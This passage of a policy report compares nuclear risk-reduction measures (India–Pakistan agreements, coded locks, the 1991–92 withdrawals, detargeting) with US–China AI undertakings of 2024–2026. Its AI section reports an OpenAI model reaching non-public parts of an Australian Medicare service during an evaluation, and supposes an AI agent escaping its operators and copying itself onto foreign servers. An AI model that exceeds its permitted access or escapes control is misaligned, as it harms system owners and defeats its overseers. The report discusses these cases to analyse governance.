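Even if the 2007 agreement was still in force, it applied only to accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and a conventional missile without a warhead is not a nuclear weapon. Pakistan could have argued that the launch created a risk of nuclear war, but under Article 2 such a risk matters only if the accident involves nuclear weapons.

The 2005 agreement on missile tests did not cover the misfire either. It requires at least three days' notice before the launch window opens for a flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies under power like an aircraft, while a ballistic missile is powered for only the first part of its flight and then coasts along a curved path. The launch was also an accident rather than a test, so India could not have given advance notice.

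The negotiators knew that the 2005 agreement left out cruise missiles. In August 2005, days after the two sides had settled its main terms, Pakistan tested its first cruise missile, the Babur, without telling India, explaining that the terms did not cover such missiles. Each country was developing cruise missiles and may have preferred not to tell the other about its tests.

An older agreement, from 1991, came closer to covering the misfire. In it, India and Pakistan agreed that if one side's aircraft accidentally entered the other's airspace, it would promptly investigate and tell the other air force the result. The text is mainly about military aircraft, so applying it to a missile would stretch its meaning. But it shows that the two governments could write a duty to explain a mistake that didn't involve nuclear weapons.

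The 1999 Lahore memorandum fits the misfire best. Its notification clause applied to any accidental or unexplained "incident" that could start a nuclear war, whether or not it involved a nuclear weapon. India could have argued that a single unarmed missile in peacetime created no such risk, or that the 2007 agreement had replaced the memorandum. Still, Pakistan would have had a much better argument under the memorandum than under the 2007 agreement, which was binding and more carefully drafted but narrower.

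Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, by contrast, puts the duty to make contact on the side whose warning system detects an unidentified object. Under that rule, Pakistan would have had to contact India if it thought the object might lead to war, even though India had fired the missile. A call from Islamabad asking what was happening would at least have made it harder for India to stay silent.

A notification duty based on what the neighbour would see, such as a missile that might cross the border, would have avoided most of these problems. Radar cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. In May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them was carrying a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated, but an accidental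 launch would pose the same difficulty.

### India's silence and Pakistan's restraint

Clearer wording might not have made India speak sooner. No agreement prevented it from calling Pakistan voluntarily, and the call would have done India little harm because Pakistan already had the wreckage. Officers first had to secure the other missiles and find out what had happened, which may explain some of the delay, but not two days. Officials probably hoped to avoid the embarrassment, or could not agree on what to admit, until Pakistan's press conference made silence pointless. A firm legal duty might have helped an official who wanted to make the call, but that official would still have had to persuade superiors to admit that the air force had mistakenly fired a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour.

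Pakistan did not retaliate, and its restraint did more than any agreement to keep the misfire from becoming a crisis. It had good reasons to suspect a mistake. There was only one missile, it hit nothing of military value, and it did not explode. The ceasefire in Kashmir was holding, so Pakistan had little reason to expect an attack. Petrov reasoned similarly about the false alarm of 1983.

Pakistan may have come close to retaliating. Bloomberg's sources said that it had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan has not confirmed this, and people on either side could have had reasons to spread the story. Pakistan chose not to fire back, but it may have let the missile pass only because its air defences could not shoot it down.

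The misfire came at a lucky time for both governments. Three years earlier, in February 2019, Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan, Pakistan retaliated the next day, and nervous Indian air defence crews shot down one of their own helicopters, killing everyone on board. If the BrahMos had misfired that week, Pakistani commanders would have had far less reason to think it was a mistake, and India's explanation, which took two days, would probably have come too late.

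## Unilateral steps without a treaty: weapon locks, the 1991–92 withdrawals and detargeting

India and Pakistan had signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, but it did not help when an Indian missile flew off course. Other rivals have changed how they control their weapons without signing anything binding. In the early 1960s, American officials let Moscow know about the coded locks on their weapons, hoping the Soviet Union would install its own. In 1991 and 1992, the American, Soviet and Russian presidents each announced withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons. Later in the 1990s, several governments promised not to aim their missiles at each other. If these steps worked as well as the 1971 agreement, making such commitments binding probably adds little.

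### Coded locks and the Ann Arbor speech

In *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a White House memorandum of 6 June, President Kennedy committed the government to buying coded locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He did so to prevent unauthorized use, not to reassure Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy was worried enough to stop sending weapons to European allies until there were plans for the locks.

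American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to know that such locks existed. Histories of the locks usually cite a speech by John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

The Michigan Daily (1962), a student newspaper, reported the speech the next day. McNaughton described restraints that the United States was already practising on its own to prevent war by accident or miscalculation and to limit the damage if war came anyway. Its safeguards against accidents were either administrative, amounting to "you may not", or physical, amounting to "you can not". The two-man rule was an administrative safeguard and a coded lock is a physical one, though the newspaper does not mention locks by name.

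McNaughton's remarks on miscalculation suggest why a government might act without waiting for its rival. When each side fears a surprise attack and has little time to decide, each may be tempted to fire first. He argued that the way to break this cycle was for at least one side to have more time, so one government could help by acting alone. An American weapon lock likewise protects Soviet cities even if the Soviets fit no locks, because it makes an unauthorized American launch less likely.

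A lock on American weapons does not protect American cities from a Soviet officer who acts without orders, which was a real danger in 1962. The Soviet Union had sent roughly a hundred warheads for short-range weapons to Cuba that autumn, though Americans learned this only decades later. The warheads had no coded locks, so Moscow relied on its officers to obey orders, having told them, in McNaughton's terms, "you may not".

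It is less clear whether McNaughton openly urged the Soviets to do anything about it. The Michigan Daily's report contains no such appeal. The reporter may have left it out, or McNaughton may have preferred to let Soviet readers draw their own conclusions, since they could easily have dismissed advice from the Pentagon as propaganda.

Telling a rival about locks carries little risk because it gives away no codes, although an enemy who knows that weapons need a code from higher commanders to fire has one more reason to attack those commanders. Better locks may also encourage a rival to keep more weapons assembled and close to the front. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for making a competitor's AI safer, and it includes a similar warning that such help could advance Chinese AI capabilities.

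### What the Soviets did with the idea

No published Soviet document appears to respond to the American disclosure or to show that it led Moscow to fit locks. A month after the speech, McNamara was still guessing how much the Soviets spent on preventing accidents.

In the early 1960s the Americans gave the Soviets information and, as far as anyone can show, received none in return. RAND describes the episode as "cooperation with the Soviet Union", which may fit later contacts but is too generous for this period. It concludes that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

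Podvig found that Soviet weapons got coded locks "much later." Soviet engineers may have been slow to take up the American idea, but it seems more likely that they developed their own locks when they needed them. As long as the Soviet military stored most warheads away from their missiles and aircraft, a lock on each one would have added little protection. The need grew as more weapons stood ready to fire, and Soviet planners could have seen that without American advice. But a general who had read about the American locks might have found it easier to argue for Soviet ones, and documents rarely record that sort of influence.

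### The withdrawals of 1991–92

In August 1991 hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. They included artillery shells, mines, bombs and the warheads of small missiles. Many were easier to move or steal than an intercontinental missile, and some were in republics that were about to become independent.

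In the early 1990s the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried to seize nuclear weapons, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. The attempt failed, and the Soviet military began moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics but had not finished by the autumn of 1991.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush unexpectedly announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. It would also remove all nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, dismantling some and putting the rest into central storage. According to Sokov and Potter, he also promised to cut the stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. In the same speech he stood down the strategic bombers waiting on the ground, armed and ready to take off.

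Bush said he would keep the naval weapons ashore only in "normal circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* takes this to mean that the United States reserved the right to redeploy them in a crisis.

Gorbachev answered eight days later, on 5 October. He promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and nuclear warheads for tactical missiles. The navy would move the tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, multipurpose submarines and land-based aircraft into central storage. The military would also remove nuclear warheads from air defence missiles, store them centrally and destroy a "portion" of them. Boris Yeltsin repeated these promises for Russia on 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, and made a somewhat deeper cut in air-launched weapons.

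Fear of losing control was an important motive on both sides, but there were others. The Americans no longer needed so many nuclear weapons abroad, and allies such as Germany and South Korea were increasingly uncomfortable about hosting them. Both governments hoped to save money, and Gorbachev, whose position at home was collapsing, wanted to improve his standing with Bush. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were willing to go further than Bush did and had prepared a plan to eliminate all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, including cruise missiles, but civilians in the Defense Department insisted on keeping many of the missiles' warheads in storage. The government did not declare those warheads redundant until 2010.

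The great advantage of parallel announcements was speed, because each president could give orders immediately and leave the other to follow. The two countries had taken nine years to negotiate the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991. During another negotiation that long, some of the Soviet warheads might have ended up with nobody in charge of them.

Bush also proposed talks on how each country protected its weapons against accidental and unauthorized use, a kind of joint work Washington had avoided in 1970. Before the end of 1991, Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. This aid makes it harder to tell how much the presidents' promises achieved by themselves.

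### A dispute that nobody could settle

Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification, but the Americans were not ready for it, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Without a treaty, the presidents exchanged no figures for how many weapons they had at the start, and neither country could inspect what the other removed.

The two sides had not even agreed on what "central storage" meant. As Sokov and Potter explain, the Americans thought it meant places far from the bases that held the missiles, ships and aircraft. The Russians thought it meant any store run by the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that looks after nuclear warheads. Some of those stores were at naval bases, near the ships that could carry the weapons. Each side could therefore believe that it was keeping its word, while the Americans saw Russian warheads in places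 from which they could quickly return to sea. General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the directorate's chief, added to the concern in 2007 when he said that Russia could put the weapons back on ships "if necessary".

The numbers were no clearer, because the presidents had mostly promised to give up shares of their stockpiles, and a share means little without the original total. In 1997 Russia and the NATO countries began exchanging figures for the percentages they had cut, but they stopped after NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999.

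The United States planned to finish its part by 1998 but extended the deadline twice, apparently for lack of money and dismantling capacity, and finished in 2003. Russia missed its own deadline of 2000. In spring 2004 its diplomats said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent and had "almost" completed the work. That October, after an American official complained publicly that Russia had not done everything it promised, Russia replied that it did not consider itself bound by the promises, which its foreign ministry described as a gesture of "goodwill".

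Yet Russia probably went on dismantling. In 2007 Verkhovtsev said it had destroyed all its warheads for ground-launched weapons, the only category that had been incomplete in 2004. He also claimed that Russia had done more than it promised, which was a cut of only 64 per cent. If an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991 is right, the difference between 64 and 75 per cent is about 2,400 warheads, more than several estimates of Russia's entire operational tactical force in the early 2000s.

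Nobody outside the Russian government can check these claims. Sokov and Potter calculate that about 5,000 weapons remained by the early 2000s, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, but their figure combines the unofficial estimate with Russia's own percentage, so it does not confirm either.

Sokov and Potter nevertheless judge the initiatives a success. They estimate that the two countries together cut 25,000 weapons or more, a deeper reduction than under any treaty, and argue that changes in the political climate did not affect it. The record mostly supports them. Russia disowned the promises in 2004 but kept carrying them out. In February 2018 its foreign ministry unexpectedly declared that the initiatives "remain fully relevant", though not legally binding. Both changes in Russia's stated position were probably political, and neither obviously affected how it carried out the promises.

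Their judgement dates from 2018, and the trend has since reversed. In 2023 Russia said it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, from which it had withdrawn such weapons in the early 1990s. The same year, the US Congress told the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Both countries are restoring options that their presidents gave up, though neither has returned to its 1991 stockpile.

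### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow, in a joint declaration rather than a treaty, that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic missiles by 30 May. Under the declaration, which FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* reproduces, the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

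The method of detargeting varied by missile. Three of the four American types carried no target information, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The older Minuteman III could not be left without a target because its computer needed a constant reference for its alignment, so crews aimed it at open ocean. In principle, a missile launched by mistake would then land in the sea or fail to reach any city.

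Detargeting was a sensible precaution while Russia was in turmoil. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* argued that if the Russian government lost control of a weapon, it would be better for that weapon not to be aimed at the United States. But the benefit was limited, because people who had seized a missile and knew how to launch it might also know how to target it. Bruce Blair argued that a Russian missile launched by accident without a target would automatically revert to its wartime target. If he was right, the Russian half of the pledge offered Americans little protection even against accidents.

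Neither side could check that the other had kept its word. The target is a set of numbers in a computer, and a missile aimed at Chicago looks exactly like one aimed at the Atlantic. Confirming the change would have required reading the missile's computer, which neither government let outsiders do. An American inspector who read a Russian missile's computer might have learned how the guidance worked or what Russia planned to hit in a war, and Russian crews could have re-entered the old targets as soon as the inspector left.

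Reversing detargeting would take "seconds to minutes", according to FAS. The Moscow Times thought Minuteman missiles would take longer because each warhead had its own fixed target. Nobody suggested that detargeting would seriously delay an American or Russian attack, and Russian commanders said the readiness of their forces "remains adequate". Critics quoted by the Arms Control Association said the pledge had no practical military significance. Its defenders valued it more as a sign of how the two governments now saw each other. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* acknowledged that some observers considered it "purely symbolic", but expected it to affect strategic thinking in other nuclear-armed countries too.

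Other governments copied the detargeting pledge, perhaps because it was so easy to make. Britain and Russia made the same promise in February 1994, and China and Russia did so later that year. In May 1997 Yeltsin surprised a NATO meeting in Paris by apparently promising to take the warheads off missiles aimed at member countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop aiming missiles at those countries, not that it would remove the warheads, which would have delayed an attack and might have been observable. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out that Russia had already exchanged detargeting promises with the United States, Britain and France, so the announcement newly covered only the NATO members without nuclear weapons.

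In Beijing on 27 June 1998, Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin pledged not to target the strategic nuclear weapons under their control at each other's countries. The pledge probably changed even less than the US–Russian one. China was then widely thought to keep its few long-range missiles without fuel or warheads, so its crews would have needed hours to prepare a launch, whatever targets were stored in the guidance computers. China had wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States refused to give, but both presidents could announce detargeting without changing their war plans.

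Leaders could also use the pledges as threats. In 2007 President Putin warned that Russia would have to aim at new targets in Europe if the United States built missile defences there. Russia could retarget its missiles quickly and without anyone seeing it, so the announcement mattered more than any change to the missiles.

### Cost, visibility and staying power

The withdrawals were the biggest sacrifice for the governments, which gave up whole types of weapon and spent more than a decade dismantling many of them. The United States also overruled decades of NATO planning about how to fight in Europe. Coded locks cost money and carried a small risk that a weapon would not fire when it should. But the United States had accepted those drawbacks for its own reasons, and telling Moscow about the locks required almost no further sacrifice, while detargeting required almost none at all.

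A step that requires sacrifice is generally easier to believe, because a government that is only pretending would rather not make one, but a rival must be able to see the sacrifice. Soviet intelligence could not look inside an American bomb in Germany to check for a lock. The withdrawals were partly visible, since artillery units lost their nuclear role, allied governments knew when weapons left their territory, and satellites could monitor storage sites. Satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a bunker, however, and the later dispute arose over this. Detargeting produced no change that a rival could observe.

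How long each step lasted depended mainly on how hard it was to undo. A government that has dismantled a warhead needs factories, money and years to replace it. A warhead in storage can be back on a ship much sooner, which is why the Americans cared where the Russians kept theirs. Locks tend to stay in place because officers and political leaders get used to the control they provide, and removing them would cost money and gain little. Detargeting is easy to reverse because a government can retarget a missile within hours, without having to explain the change to a parliament.

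Whether there was a treaty does not explain this pattern. The promises about tactical weapons were the vaguest about numbers but led to the largest change, because both governments badly wanted the weapons gone. The detargeting pledge had an exact deadline and a joint text but changed very little.

### What a signature adds

The coded locks offer the closest comparison with Article 1 of the 1971 agreement. McNaughton described the American safeguards without asking for anything in return, and nine years later the Soviet Union signed a promise to maintain its own. Historians have not been able to trace a particular Soviet safeguard to either event. Both may still have had an effect, since the Soviet archives are mostly closed, but there is little reason to think that the 1971 promise improved Soviet safeguards more than McNaughton's disclosure did.

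It is also doubtful that a signature would have prevented the quarrel over central storage. The term would have been just as ambiguous if Bush and Gorbachev had signed their announcements as they stood. To prevent the quarrel, negotiators would have had to work out what the term meant and how many weapons each side had. That would have taken time, and in 1991 nobody wanted to wait. Negotiation does not always make terms clear, either. The 1971 negotiators had more than a year and still left "accidental" and "incident" undefined.

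A binding agreement seems to matter more for exchanging information. The voluntary exchange of percentages between Russia and NATO lasted about two years and ended with the first serious crisis. By contrast, the Standing Consultative Commission was still meeting in 1985, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and some of the worst years of the Cold War. After suspending New START in 2023, Russia said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the commission existed mainly for the SALT agreements, and launch notices are routine and reveal little that satellites would miss. But officials find it easier to continue a dull exchange in bad times if they can say that an agreement requires it, and stopping means deciding to break or suspend that agreement.

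Governments disagree about how much a formal agreement matters. In November 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut the American nuclear arsenal by two-thirds without one, citing his father's initiatives as an example. Putin was willing to match the cut but strongly preferred a treaty, and the two settled on a very short one in May 2002. In January 2013 President Obama suggested that a joint declaration could lower the warhead limit in New START by about a third, partly to avoid a fight in the Senate. Russia refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

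Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia mistrusts informal arrangements and is more comfortable with negotiated, binding ones. This is a little odd, because in 2004 the Russian government dismissed its own promises as goodwill. But it may have learned from both making and receiving such promises that a president of either country can change a policy that a predecessor announced in a speech.

The 1971 agreement bound both governments without a Senate vote, which places it between a presidential speech and a treaty. It remained in force during the withdrawals of 1991–92, when Soviet and then Russian crews moved thousands of warheads by rail and road through a disintegrating country. The presidents' announcements included no general duty to warn the other side if something went wrong in transit, but Article 2 of the agreement already required Moscow to do so if a warhead seemed likely to detonate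 and the accident could lead to war.

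## US–China undertakings on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China have made announcements about AI instead of signing an agreement, much as Bush and Gorbachev did with tactical nuclear weapons in 1991. Since November 2024 their leaders have endorsed human control over nuclear decisions and agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an AI incident channel for warning each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military action. The two governments' published accounts of these understandings do not always match.

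### Human control over nuclear decisions

In November 2023 the United States and China recognized the need for formal talks on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the Sandia weapons laboratory, calls the results modest.

At their meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known US–China undertaking on AI of the period, and both governments reported it in their summaries of the meeting.

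Neither president gave up much, since a leader has the same reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons from a machine as from a submarine crew. Neither country had announced plans to automate that decision. The pledge could still reassure each side, which might suspect the other of secretly automating its command system to retaliate faster. But the two leaders described no safeguards and arranged no way to verify compliance.

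The undertakings also dealt only with the last step before a launch, the decision to order it. In the false alarm of June 1980, American officers caught the computer's mistake because other screens showed the sensors' own data. If a future warning system used AI to combine all that data, officers might have nothing to check its conclusions against, even though a human would still decide whether to launch.

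Biden and Xi also did not specify which human should be in control. Unlike Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, their statement does not cover unauthorized use, because a human is still in control when an officer fires a missile without orders. Biden left office two months later. The understanding has no more legal force than the withdrawal promises that Russia dismissed as "goodwill" in 2004, and it is unclear whether President Donald Trump considers himself bound by it.

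### An agreement to talk, May 2026

Official US–China talks on AI stopped after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers the decision significant but finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without talking.

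Some websites, several of them apparently machine-written, report that the presidents signed an AI pact in Beijing, or that the two countries had already reached an accord in February 2026. Neither claim fits Xiao's account or the official statements of September 2026, in which both governments presented their AI arrangements as new. The broader result of the Beijing summit was a general agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Chinese officials have used the phrase ever since.

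### Two texts from one summit

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on the AI incident channel in his meetings with Chinese officials, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When the visit ended, each government released its own list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both the American list and the one released by China's State Council, the country's cabinet.

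The two passages have nearly the same structure. In both, the countries will hold a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, will meet again around November, and have agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both passages evidently come from a common draft.

The main difference is the name of the technology. The American passage refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. However, the Chinese government did not use the term in its own text.

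This may be only a courtesy to Trump that Chinese officials saw no need to repeat at home. The wording could matter in a dispute over an incident, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. On a literal reading of the American text, the channel would not cover an accident with a less capable system, although Beijing could expect to hear about it. The Americans and Russians had a similar disagreement over the term "central storage".

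The two accounts also differ in smaller ways. The White House said the two countries have "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text says they agreed to establish it. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council promised it "in" November. Both called it the next exchange, which implies an earlier one, probably the round of AI safety talks that officials had planned for mid-September, before Xi's visit.

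The US and Chinese armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on crisis communication and prevention, according to *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua lists this separately from the eight outcomes the presidents approved and does not connect it with AI. The memorandum could still be relevant, because damage to a military network by an AI system might look like an attack.

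Analysts did not regard any of this as a breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, did see value in the working-level contacts. He told the Associated Press that they suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which quotes him, describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

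### How the AI incident channel would work

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech. He also expected officials to compare how each country checks its most capable models before release, and how it keeps "human judgment firmly in command".

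These last two subjects come closest to safeguards, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's published summary did not list them. Even in the American account, given by Bessent, the two countries would exchange good practice without promising to adopt it.

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The comparison is fair, because the United States and the Soviet Union set up their line in 1963 without promising to use it for anything in particular, and did not agree on which incidents to report until 1971. But the 1963 memorandum specified the circuits and who would maintain them, and the United States and China have published nothing comparable. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up, and neither government is known to have announced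 that the channel is working.

It is also unclear who would answer a message. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury would be an unusual place to receive a night-time warning that a model was attacking a power grid. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, by contrast, have an established office in each capital, staffed around the clock. An AI channel could connect diplomats, armed forces or technical agencies, and the choice would affect how quickly the recipients understood a message. Military officers would respond quickly but might be the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

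The threshold for using the channel is harder to settle. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes found the same gaps in the public statements. Bessent spoke only of serious incidents. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement is also vague, but it names a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war, which gives officials something to test an incident against.

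An incident in June 2026 shows how much is undecided. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would probably have wanted a prompt warning, because its security agencies might have taken the intrusion for American espionage. Yet a Washington official could have judged in good faith that access to some health statistics was not serious.

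The official might also not have known about it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The 1971 agreement covered weapons held by the two governments that signed it, so the officers responsible for a bomb reported to the same president who would send the warning. Private companies run most of the advanced models in the United States, and a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Neither the United States nor China mentioned private companies in its September passage on AI.

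Finally, the two sides have not explained what should happen after a warning. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared idea of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose Beijing reported that a Chinese AI agent had escaped its operators and was copying itself onto American servers. US officials would want to know whether they could shut the agent down without Beijing treating that as a hostile act, and whether Beijing would help. In the 1971 agreement, the Soviet Union and the United States had at least promised to make every effort to render a nuclear weapon harmless if it was involved in a comparable incident.

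### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On CNBC the next day, Bessent described a new understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length.

He described the agreement in more than one way. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a patrol drone's decision whether to fire at a boat, but the other two would cover it only if sinking the boat counted as major.

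The presidents more likely agreed to the narrower version, because Bessent repeated it and because both countries are developing weapons that act faster than a person can. But "major" has no public definition, so each side would decide for itself which operations count, making the understanding self-judging in practice, like Article 1 of the 1971 agreement. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack would count as a military operation. This gap is important because Bessent complained in the same interview about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

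"A human being involved" is also a much lower standard than the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. A single officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on an AI-generated list would meet it. Bessent did not explain how much the person must know or whether they must be able to stop the operation once it has begun.

China's main account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm the understanding. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is broader than what Bessent described and compatible with it, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what should happen. The account does not mention military operations in connection with AI, or any agreement on the subject.

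A Chinese official may have confirmed the understanding elsewhere. Beijing may also have left it out because it did not want to limit its armed forces in public, or because the presidents had only indicated that they shared an idea and Bessent reported this as an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

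Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, but had not gone into what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The dialogue promised for November may not have taken place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described it as a Shenzhen dialogue. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent, in the Reuters report, mentioned a session of officials afterwards. Perhaps Trump and Xi's conversation was meant to count as the dialogue, or officials met without publicity. The two presidents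 are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The reasons each government gives

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He repeated the idea almost word for word in Shenzhen. His statement covers more than weapons. It amounts to a call for AI controllability, meaning that the people responsible for an AI system can direct, correct and stop it.

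That November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, explained the worry in more detail in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. The essay does not bind the Chinese government, but Qiushi's editors do not usually publish alarming claims that the leadership would reject, so the concern is probably more than a talking point for summits.

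Chinese officials also doubt American safeguards. Before the September summit, Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told reporters that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. McNamara had similar doubts in 1963 about Soviet spending on accident prevention. China also has a competitive interest in stricter American rules, which might slow companies that are ahead of its own, and it objects to the export controls that keep the best American chips from Chinese developers.

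The American position is more divided. Bessent argues that the two countries can compete and still manage common dangers. He told CNBC that the understanding on military action had "nothing to do with competition", and insisted in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

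Trump accepted the channel but resisted almost any measure that might accompany it. Just before the September meeting, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". After agreeing to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

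These positions can be reconciled. A president who opposes regulating companies can still agree to a telephone line, or to keep a human in charge of his own armed forces. It is much harder to see how he could promise Beijing that private American models will remain under human control, because his government would need some authority over the companies to keep that promise.

### Safeguards, notices and talks

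Sorted by what they would require a government to do, the undertakings are mostly promises to talk.

| Undertaking | Kind | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Safeguard pledge, in the form of a shared principle | Both governments reported it; no measures named |
| Start of an AI dialogue (May 2026) | Promise to talk | None beyond the decision itself |
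| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Promise to talk | Risks and benefits; next exchange around November |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Promise to set up a line, not yet a notification duty | No published threshold, staffing or response |
| Military crisis memorandum (September 2026) | Promise to sign an agreement | Crisis communication and prevention |
| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Safeguard pledge, on the American account | "Major" undefined; absent from Xinhua's account |

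The minimal guardrails Trump mentioned to NBC do not fit any of these categories, because he and Xi had not discussed what the guardrails would be.

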